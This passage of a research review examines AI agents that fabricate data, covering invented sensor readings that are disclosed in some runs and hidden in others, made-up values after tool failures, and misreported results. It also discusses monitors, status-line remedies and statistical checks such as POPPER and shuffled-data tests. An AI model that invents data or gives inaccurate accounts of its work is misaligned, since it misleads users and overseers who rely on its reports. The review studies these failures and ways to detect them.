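Without the pressure, agents generated data about as often but nearly always admitted it. With the pressure, six models invented readings for the sensor file in all three runs, and each of them disclosed this in at least one run and hid it in at least one other. The prompt and file were the same each time, so whether a reader learned that the data were invented was largely a matter of chance, even though the researchers had set the sampling temperature to zero to minimise randomness.

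These counts conflict with the paper's statement that all seven models generated synthetic data across the missing-data scenarios, which would imply a rate far above 57%. The run-by-run results explain the difference. GPT-5.2 generated no data in any of its 18 runs. With pressure, no model generated data for the electricity task, because that file held a real week of readings. The other six models generated data in all three runs of each of the remaining two tasks, which gives 36 runs. GPT-5.2 did, however, receive one misconduct label for a missing-data task in the main test.

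Synthetic data can be useful, for example to test code before the real data arrive, and a report that labels every result as simulated is not a fabrication. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a limitation in one section and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged, so an engineer who turned straight to the maintenance schedule would still be misled.

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the models produced synthetic data, so Yang and colleagues infer that the models have an intrinsic bias towards completing tasks. The experiment does not quite establish this, because some pressure remained in the list of tools, which the software adds to any system prompt and which still described quitting as "project failure". In a fairer test, the prompt would describe stopping as a valid result.

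### Errors that a tool reports and errors that it hides

A tool can fail while appearing to work, which is harder to recognise than an empty file. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using 1,024 questions about fictional records, such as a bank balance or the stock of a product. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. Since the records were fictional, the model could not have learned the answers in training.

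The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented, without a warning, a value that the tool's result did not support, or if it refused for a false reason, such as a made-up privacy policy. Their main analysis covers 688 questions and leaves out another 336 that asked for something the tool did not offer. A model that refused those questions for that reason was telling the truth, but the language model that judged the answers had wrongly marked such refusals as dishonest.

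The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predates Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. In what they call the deployment prompt, the researchers instructed it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.10% of its answers were dishonest. The table gives the rate for each kind of failure, with 86 questions in each row.

| Status reported by the tool | What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
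|---|---|---|
| Success | A redaction mark in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Success | Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Success | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success | Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Success | No data | 8.1% |
| Success | A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Error | A server error | 0.0% |
| Error | A time-out | 0.0% |

The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error. The highest rate needs careful reading because the table does not separate two kinds of fabrication: repeating a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" as if it were the balance, and inventing a balance such as $4,182.30. Most readers would notice the placeholder, but they would have no reason to doubt the invented balance.

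Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and could be solved another way if a tool failed. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. They introduced nine kinds of fault, including time-outs, denied permission, corrupted output and results with missing data, and ran each of four models 525 times with faults.

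| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer | Correct answer | No answer or admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many wrong ones, so a model can be good at recovering from faults without reliably reporting when it fails to recover. Agents gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system refused permission to read a file.

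In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but the error is closer to misattribution because the agent calculated the number from the rows it had.

The researchers tested whether the content of the tool's response caused the wrong answers by changing only that content and keeping the task, the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit message that the data were unavailable. This is good causal evidence that plausible but incomplete data lead agents into error.

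An explicit message did not reduce the rate of wrong answers to zero, whereas a reported error did in the single look-ups that Sethi and colleagues tested. This may be because a longer task gives an agent other material from which to construct an answer. The rate also varied between models. With an explicit message, DeepSeek-V4 gave no wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B gave them in 33% of runs, nearly as often as with partial data.

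### Retries and honesty

Kaynar and colleagues found that when retrying could not fix a fault, agents that retried more gave wrong answers less often. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once gave wrong answers in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times. Of the runs with three or more repeats, 82.2% ended with neither a correct answer nor a false claim. The researchers attribute this pattern to "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds an answer on them.

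Much of the difference between retry groups seems to come from the kind of fault, so the pattern does not show that retrying makes an agent more honest. Partial data do not look like a failure, so most runs with partial data fell into the low-retry group whatever the agent did. When a tool refused access, which is always visible, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often agents retried.

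A separate count gives better evidence of silent ingestion. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a wrong answer. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often would have helped.

Written reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that something is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues made agents act without written reasoning, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all faulted runs, and from 38% to 52% of those with partial data. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the agents mostly gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure.

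### A required line for reporting failure

Sethi and colleagues tried several additions to the deployment prompt. The most successful instructed the model to begin its answer with a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" if the tool's result was unusable, for instance because it was empty, redacted or unreadable. This cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the answers to the 688 questions, 92 improved and one got worse. Two instructions to verify the tool's result, without a status line, reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%.

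Many developers build agents on ready-made frameworks, which come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues examined nine and found none that specified what a model should do when a tool fails. Of the prompts they tested, CrewAI's produced dishonest answers most often. Adding the status line to that prompt reduced the rate of such answers from 28.3% to 6.1% on topics the researchers had not used to choose the remedy.

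A simple filter could also reject any answer without the line, because nearly half of the answers that omitted it were fabrications. More than 99% of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest reports.

The researchers think that the line works because it gives the model a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the line also lists several kinds of bad result that appeared in the test and makes the model classify the result before it answers. The comparison does not clearly separate these effects. It also does not show whether the line would make a model reject good data, because every tool call in the benchmark failed. Anyone who adopts the line should also test it on questions where the tool works.

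A general instruction to be honest had a smaller effect. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. The share of wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system refused permission. With partial data it did not fall (38% before and 40% after), presumably because an agent cannot report a gap it has not detected.

The same researchers also tested a monitor that combined ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, Sonnet could advise the agent after each step. At the end, the code checked whether the main numbers in the answer appeared in any tool output and recalculated some sums and averages. The agent could then revise an answer that failed the check.

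With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks. The monitor helped much less with partial data, where wrong answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs it never intervened, because no error appeared. A total calculated from half a table also passes the check, since it matches the rows the agent received.

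### Flaws that an agent notices and ignores

Agents sometimes note a problem and carry on without fixing it. In one task that Yang and colleagues wrote, a retailer set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. A correlation between advertising and sales therefore could not show that advertising raised sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a code comment suggesting a way to deal with this, but then ran a regression that did not address the problem and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

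In another task, flame speed should have fallen steadily as pressure rose, but the data contained a jump from about 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres per second. Kimi 2.5 Pro split the data at the jump, which it presented as evidence of two kinds of combustion. It offered four physical explanations and did not consider measurement error.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar case in a longer project, in which an agent pooled the results of earlier studies. When it tried to read one of them, it received a message that the numbers were inside images and could not be read or estimated. The agent then made up some of the averages in its code and reported a statistically significant effect. It called this step a "reconstruction", but its main conclusion depended on invented data.

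These cases illustrate the behaviour but do not show how common it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists "knowing fabrication" among the problems that researchers found by examining the model's internal activity.

### Why the rate changes when the weights do not

Most of these experiments tested the same model, with the same weights, under different conditions. Adding a status line cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of dishonest answers by a factor of 16, and changing the tool's response raised the rate from zero to 45.3%. Limited memory cannot explain these differences, because the model's memory did not change and could not have held a fictional bank balance anyway.

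Superposition is harder to rule out, because different text produces different activations and therefore different interference. But with the status line, the model labelled nearly all the failed results as failures, which suggests that it could recognise them. A test that also included usable results would provide stronger evidence. Memory and superposition may still influence which false value a model produces, but they do not by themselves explain why it invents a value in one condition and reports a failure in another.

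Failure to notice better explains errors with partial data. It fits the findings that the rate was zero when a tool reported an error, that removing written reasoning did harm, and that the honesty instruction did not help with half a table. It explains the invented sensor readings poorly, because an agent that writes code to generate thousands of rows has probably noticed that the file contains none. It also does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored the problem it had identified in the advertising data.

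Some of those cases could have occurred because there was no named way to report failure, and the status line is the best evidence for this. But the agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* had a "quit" command, and most still invented data. Their instructions forbade stopping and described quitting as a failure, which may have cancelled the command's benefit. A way to report failure probably helps only if the instructions describe using it as acceptable.

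Training that rewards completion would explain why models generate data even when they are not told to finish. Accuracy scores that give no credit for abstaining would encourage the same habit. With the same prompt and the same empty file, GPT-5.2 never generated data and the other six models usually did. The behaviour therefore also depends on the weights, and a learned habit is a more likely explanation for the difference than storage capacity. None of the three main studies trained a model, so they could not test this directly.

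*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) took models that already reported their failures, most of them small, and trained them further with rewards that depended only on solving the task. When the researchers repeated this training, the share of failures that the model admitted varied much more between repetitions than the share of tasks it solved, so rewarding only success left honesty about failure largely to chance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when such rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a way to predict this before training. Its experiments also used small models, so it is uncertain whether the prediction holds for larger ones.

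Anthropic reports that a few tasks used to train a large commercial model began at a login screen but did not supply a password, and ended up rewarding the model for guessing one. In a later test on different tasks, all the Claude models tried to guess passwords in every run. The company concluded that the behaviour had spread beyond the faulty tasks, and removed those tasks from later training. The example concerns passwords rather than data, but it shows how a developer can accidentally reward a model for continuing when something essential is missing.

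OpenAI has offered a similar explanation for the behaviour of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which included making up research results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the company partly blamed "overeagerness to complete the task".

### Missing data in working systems

Fabrication is probably much rarer in ordinary use than in tests where every task contains a fault. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, and made-up results were only one kind of objectionable behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

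*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 responses from a deployed flight-search agent. In 1,245, the agent listed only rows that its tools had delivered. In 25, it garbled or recombined details of real flights. In the other five, the agent had never received the table it needed and invented a whole one, with flight numbers such as UA123.

Tools that scientists use also fail without reporting an error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools that give agents access to scientific resources such as databases of genes and clinical trials. The most frequent problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times, while a whole function was missing 8 times. The audit was not exhaustive, so it does not give a failure rate.

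Developers could turn many of these hidden failures into reported errors before the model receives the result. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. In the hospital example, a short program could compare the number of rows the agent received with the 200 in the database and return an error if they differed, so the agent would not have to notice the missing rows itself.

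## Hypotheses, plans and interpretations tested against outcomes

A row count can reveal a truncated file, but it cannot show whether a new hypothesis is true, a plan will work or a conclusion follows from the results. A hypothesis needs to be tested with an experiment or with data that were not used to form it, and a plan with a simulation or a trial run. Interpretations are the hardest of the three to check. One useful approach is to give the agent data for which the researchers already know the right conclusion.

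### Predicting relations that biologists reported later

Researchers can test a model's hypotheses without a laboratory by asking it about discoveries made after its training. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built such a test, TruthHypo, from a database of relations between genes, chemicals and diseases in biomedical papers. They took relations from papers published from 2024 onwards, removed any pair that papers from before 2023 had linked, and kept only relations that more than one paper reported. They also added pairs with no recorded relation. For each of 2,024 pairs, the model had to choose between a positive relation, a negative relation and no relation.

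The four models are now old. Each answered first from memory and then with extracts from the pre-2023 papers and database entries.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with papers and database |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 67% |

Always choosing the most common answer for each kind of pair would score 41%. The smallest model scored only slightly higher when it answered from memory, and slightly lower when it had the extracts.

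Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can often identify a link even when they get its direction wrong, but their results do not support this for models working from memory. Their F1 score combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model predicts. Two-thirds of the pairs have a real link, so a program that always predicted one would score 80%. From memory, GPT-4o scored 81% on chemicals and genes, 75% on diseases and genes, and 72% on pairs of genes. With the extracts it scored 90%, 83% and 86%, so outside evidence helped it find links.

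The test is also biased against new ideas. "No relation" means only that the database contains none, so a model that proposes a true but unpublished link gets the question wrong.

### Scoring the reasons behind a hypothesis

Xiong and colleagues also tried to pick out true hypotheses by checking the explanations a model gave for them. Their method, KnowHD, splits each explanation into single claims and searches the older papers and database for material about each one. A language model then judges whether that material fully supports the claim. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the share of claims judged fully supported, so the judging model's errors affect it.

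With both sources available, GPT-4o mini was right on 61% of the chemical and gene pairs, and on 73% of those with a groundedness score above 80%. The researchers then had it generate five hypotheses for every pair and kept the best-grounded one, which raised overall accuracy from 60% to 63%. When the model worked from memory, a majority vote among the five hypotheses was 62% accurate, compared with 60% for choosing by groundedness.

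The evidence from open-ended hypotheses is weaker. Two experts compared 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and chose the well-grounded one as more likely to be true 59% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test on 108 independent choices, but the choices may not be independent because both experts judged the same pairs. The result also rests on expert opinion rather than experiments. Ranking by groundedness could favour safe ideas over new ones, since a well-grounded hypothesis stays close to existing knowledge.

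### Drug pairs tested on cancer cells

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4's hypotheses in the laboratory. They asked it for pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a standard breast-cancer cell line, but spare MCF10A, a non-cancerous breast cell line. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all consisting of drugs for other conditions, such as alcoholism and high cholesterol. The researchers found none of these pairs in the cancer literature.

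They scored each pair by how much more it affected the cancer cells than the stronger drug did alone. They then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Pairs with a positive score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposals | 12 | 5 | −4.84 to 4.83 |
| Positive controls (cancer drugs) | 2 | 1 | −2.59 and 1.02 |
| Negative controls | 2 | 0 | −9.25 and −3.85 |
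| Proposals after feedback | 4 | 3 | −2.49 to 1.81 |

Three of the first 12 pairs scored above both positive controls, and eight scored higher on the cancer cells than on the non-cancerous ones. The researchers retested three of the pairs with positive scores, and all three stayed positive. They did not retest the highest-scoring pair, itraconazole (an antifungal) with atenolol (a blood-pressure drug).

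These results show that a model can propose new pairs that pass a first laboratory test. The researchers did not test randomly chosen pairs, so the results do not show that it chooses better than chance. Twelve of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's proposals were toxic to the cancer cells on their own, so other combinations of them might have scored well too. The controls were also weak. GPT-4 had chosen them, and nine of its 12 proposals beat the worse of the two positive controls. The experiment used cells in a dish, so it does not show that the pairs would work in patients.

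GPT-4 also gave a reason for each pair. It explained the itraconazole and atenolol pair partly by itraconazole "disrupting cell membrane integrity". Itraconazole does this in fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make, as GPT-4 correctly answered when the researchers asked it directly. This pair had the best score, but the experiment did not reveal that GPT-4's explanation for it was false.

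### When an unfounded idea is useful

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that some hallucinations are useful in science because they are new hypotheses that an experiment can test. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Genesis*, which describes a robot laboratory for studying yeast. But both groups consider invented references unacceptable.

The useful part of GPT-4's output was the pairing of itraconazole with atenolol, which the researchers could have tested without the explanation. The statement about cell membranes is still false even if the drugs work together.

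The argument depends on ideas being tested. *Genesis* describes a planned laboratory that can run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, where a wrong idea would waste very few resources. A wrong idea that leads to a clinical trial wastes far more, and one that reaches a paper's conclusion untested may mislead readers for years. GPT-4's last set of proposals included a pair that had already failed in the first round, so the researchers still had to screen its ideas against their own records.

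### Combining tests without multiplying false positives

Some false hypotheses pass tests by luck. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If an agent runs up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis and accepts it at the first p-value below 0.1, it will accept the hypothesis about 41% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$.

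Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system, POPPER, that limits this risk. It takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. The system states the null hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate the immune protein interleukin-2.
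2. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as the absence of a certain correlation. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns but not the data, so it cannot choose a test because the result looks good.
3. A separate check by a language model rejects the proposal if the null hypothesis does not really imply it.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test, which returns a p-value.
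5. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
6. It rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false positives. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

An e-value is a number, zero or greater, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. POPPER calculates it as

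$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If there is no effect, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of $e$ over that range is exactly 1.

Multiplying e-values is like betting repeatedly in a fair casino game. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each bet will end with at most £1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. Their chance of reaching £10 is at most one in ten, because a higher chance would push the average above £1. Similarly, if the null hypothesis is true, the product of the e-values has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The system can therefore check the results after every test and stop at any point without raising that chance above 10%.

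Huang and colleagues give the ZAP70 hypothesis as an example. Their published totals match $\kappa = 0.5$, with a failed test counted as 0.5.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity | None (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
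| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 10, so the system rejects the null hypothesis after the fourth test. At this value of $\kappa$, a p-value above 0.25 lowers the product, and a test can reach the threshold by itself only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

### How well the error limit held

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets so that every hypothesis about them became false. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of published hypotheses from six fields, and hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. The target false-positive rate was 10%.

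| Measure | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, full system | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses confirmed, full system | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and does not allow for stopping early. The comparison supports the use of e-values. The row without the relevance check is just as important, because it shows that the mathematics cannot make up for a test barely related to the hypothesis.

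These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The false positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose to 78% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but was 3% with OpenAI's o1. The guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests relevant, and both depend on the model. The researchers found that the most common cause of the system's failures was a misinterpreted p-value (36%), followed by an ineffective test (28%), while hallucination accounted for less than 1%.

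The relevance requirement is easy to break when a hypothesis is about causes. In the hospital example, the null hypothesis is that telephone calls have no effect on readmissions. This does not imply equal readmission rates for patients who were and were not called, because the nurses mostly called patients with short stays. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, a test of the raw gap would give an e-value above 1,000 and wrongly confirm a false hypothesis in one step. The second ZAP70 test has a similar weakness, since two genes can both be active in immune tissue without one regulating the other. Shuffling the columns removes these patterns, so the measured error rates do not cover this kind of mistake.

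Even a valid 10% limit on the false-positive rate leaves many false discoveries if most of the hypotheses are false. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and the system confirms 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will confirm 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so only about a quarter of those it confirms will be true. A user with that many hypotheses needs a stricter threshold, or a second test on new data for those that pass.

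Nine human experts tested some of the interleukin-2 hypotheses and took almost ten times as long as POPPER. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, and they confirmed a similar share of the true hypotheses, though the group was too small to rule out a real difference.

### Actions that do not advance the task

A plan consists of actions, which are not true or false in the way that statements are. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, therefore define a hallucinated action by its effect. An action $a_t$ is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task:

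$$\mathbb{E}\{T_{t+1} \mid a_0, \dots, a_t\} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\{T_t \mid a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}\}$$

Here $T_t$ is the time remaining at step $t$ if every later action is optimal. The application is recovery from a cyberattack, where hallucinated actions include repairing a weakness that does not exist and shutting down a computer that the attack never touched. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of hallucination because it also covers actions that are useless but involve no false claim.

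Their system repeats a loop at each step of the plan. A language model generates three candidate actions and predicts how much time would remain after each. The system then measures how well the predictions agree:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T^i - \overline{T}\right)^2\right)$$

$N$ is the number of candidates, $T^i$ is the prediction for candidate $i$, and $\overline{T}$ is the average prediction. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.9, determines how heavily disagreement counts. If $\lambda$ is above a threshold, the system selects the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and tests the leading candidate in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) or asks an expert. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates.

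The researchers set a strict threshold of 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 remaining steps give $\lambda = 1$, but 5, 5 and 6 give 0.82, so the system would abstain. If the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are identical.

### What the guarantee covers

To choose the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates whose leading action they knew was hallucinated. They ranked the sets by agreement and used the 96th set's agreement as the threshold. They prove that if a new set with a hallucinated leading action comes from the same distribution as these 100, the chance that the system fails to abstain is at most 5%.

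This guarantee is narrower than a 5% error rate among the actions the system selects. Suppose it considers 200 sets, half of them with a hallucinated leading action. If it lets through about five of those and only 45 of the other sets, about one selected action in ten is hallucinated. The loop also gives a bad action several chances to get through. A 5% chance in each of three independent rounds gives a total chance of about 14%. Feedback also changes the candidates, so they may no longer resemble the 100 examples.

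Agreement between predictions can also be misleading, as it can for factual questions. Three useless actions with the same optimistic prediction would pass the check. The digital twin could show that they are useless, but the system uses it only when the predictions disagree.

Over 25 incidents from four public datasets, the system nevertheless needed an average of 12.0 actions to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models used on their own. Those models have since been superseded. The system used a 14-billion-parameter model with extra training in security. When both the predictions and the feedback were removed, the same model needed about 21 actions, so the advantage came from them and not from the extra training. Removing abstention raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%.

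In achieving this improvement, the system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The larger models received no such feedback, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with a simulator.

### Separate programs that check plans

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning, argued that language models should propose plans and separate programs should verify them. The evidence at the time supported this approach. Zhang and colleagues report in their 2025 review that leading models often failed at Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and could not tell whether their own plans were correct. The models succeeded more often when paired with traditional planning software.

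Those findings are about older models and do not establish a limit on current ones. More recently, the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That figure covers all the tasks, from graphic design to short research articles, so it does not measure planning alone.

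A checker would be useful even if models planned well. A Blocksworld checker tracks the position of every block and rejects any move that the rules forbid, however the plan was produced. A similar program for data analysis could confirm that each column exists, that every group has enough rows and that the chosen test suits the type of data. It would reject the hospital agent's plan to adjust for smoking. But it would accept a plan to compare the raw readmission rates of patients who were telephoned and those who were not, even though that comparison cannot show whether the calls work. Such a checker can establish that a plan will run, but judging whether the plan answers the question requires interpretation.

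### Looking for a signal in shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested an agent's interpretations by giving it data with no relations to find. They took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column independently. This kept the values but destroyed the relations between columns, so the right answer became "no evidence". The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote and ran its own analysis, then answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

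The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its real form and 100 times shuffled. The runs also included changes that should not affect a careful analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns, generic column names, or a statement that the answer was probably yes or probably no. The researchers then applied two checks. The "yes" check asks whether the average score on the real data is clearly above 50. The overlap check compares the spread of scores on real and shuffled data:

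$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

where each $f$ is a smoothed distribution of the scores. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
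| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
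| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout help dyslexic readers? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with age and culture? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

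On shuffled data, the average was below 50 for every question, so the agent did not usually claim a signal in noise, but in some runs it did. Rewolinski and colleagues do not report how many of these false "yes" answers there were, but they explain how most of them arose.

In some runs the agent misread its own statistics. On shuffled data about affairs, its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so neither showed evidence of a relation. It still concluded that people with children had fewer affairs and gave a score of 80, even though its instructions said to answer no when results were not significant.

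In other runs the agent tried several analyses and based its answer on the most favourable one. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, one of three factors had a p-value of 0.012 and the other two showed no effect. A second type of model showed no effect for any factor, but the agent still gave a score of 60, a "weak yes". With three independent tests, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck 14% of the time.

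### Reading the two checks

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a positive answer was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run of the agent could produce one for any of them. For five of those six, the agent's average score on the real data was well below 50, so it mostly answered no, which may be correct.

The school dataset is the exception, with an overlap of 0.28. The agent's average score was 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, so the signal clearly affected its answers. The scores overlapped because those on the real data varied widely from run to run. This instability is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but it is not a tendency to find patterns in noise.

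For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same classification as all 100. The mortgage dataset, with an average just above the midpoint, needed nearly all 100. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score, but this did not help much in judging how stable the conclusion was. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true frequency on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

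Human analysts also disagree. In an earlier project, 29 teams analysed the football data, and 76% of their reports supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. Some of the agent's instability therefore comes from questions that have more than one reasonable analysis.

Full shuffling cannot detect a wrong explanation of a real pattern. In the hospital example, it would remove the gap between telephoned patients and the others. An agent that answered no on the shuffled table and "calls prevent readmissions" on the real one could pass both checks even though its conclusion was false. A better test would shuffle the telephone column separately among patients with short stays and patients with long stays. That removes any effect of the calls but keeps the tendency to call short-stay patients, so the misleading gap of about ten points remains. An agent that still credited the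 calls would fail this test. Rewolinski and colleagues mention alterations that preserve more of the data's structure as future work.

One other alteration left just enough of the signal to explain 1% of the variation in the outcome, instead of removing it completely. The agent then tended to answer yes for the football and mortgage data. In a large dataset such a weak relation can be statistically significant, but it may be too small to justify a decision.

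### Which statements in a report hold up

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, running analyses and reading papers, and then writes reports. Every statement in them cites either code or a publication. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the system's code or citations. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

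| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the least reliable type of statement, but only 19 were evaluated, so the share that is accurate in reports like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance, and their evaluators noted that it makes excessively strong claims. A typical discovery in its reports rests on 25 claims, so about five of them would be wrong at the overall error rate.

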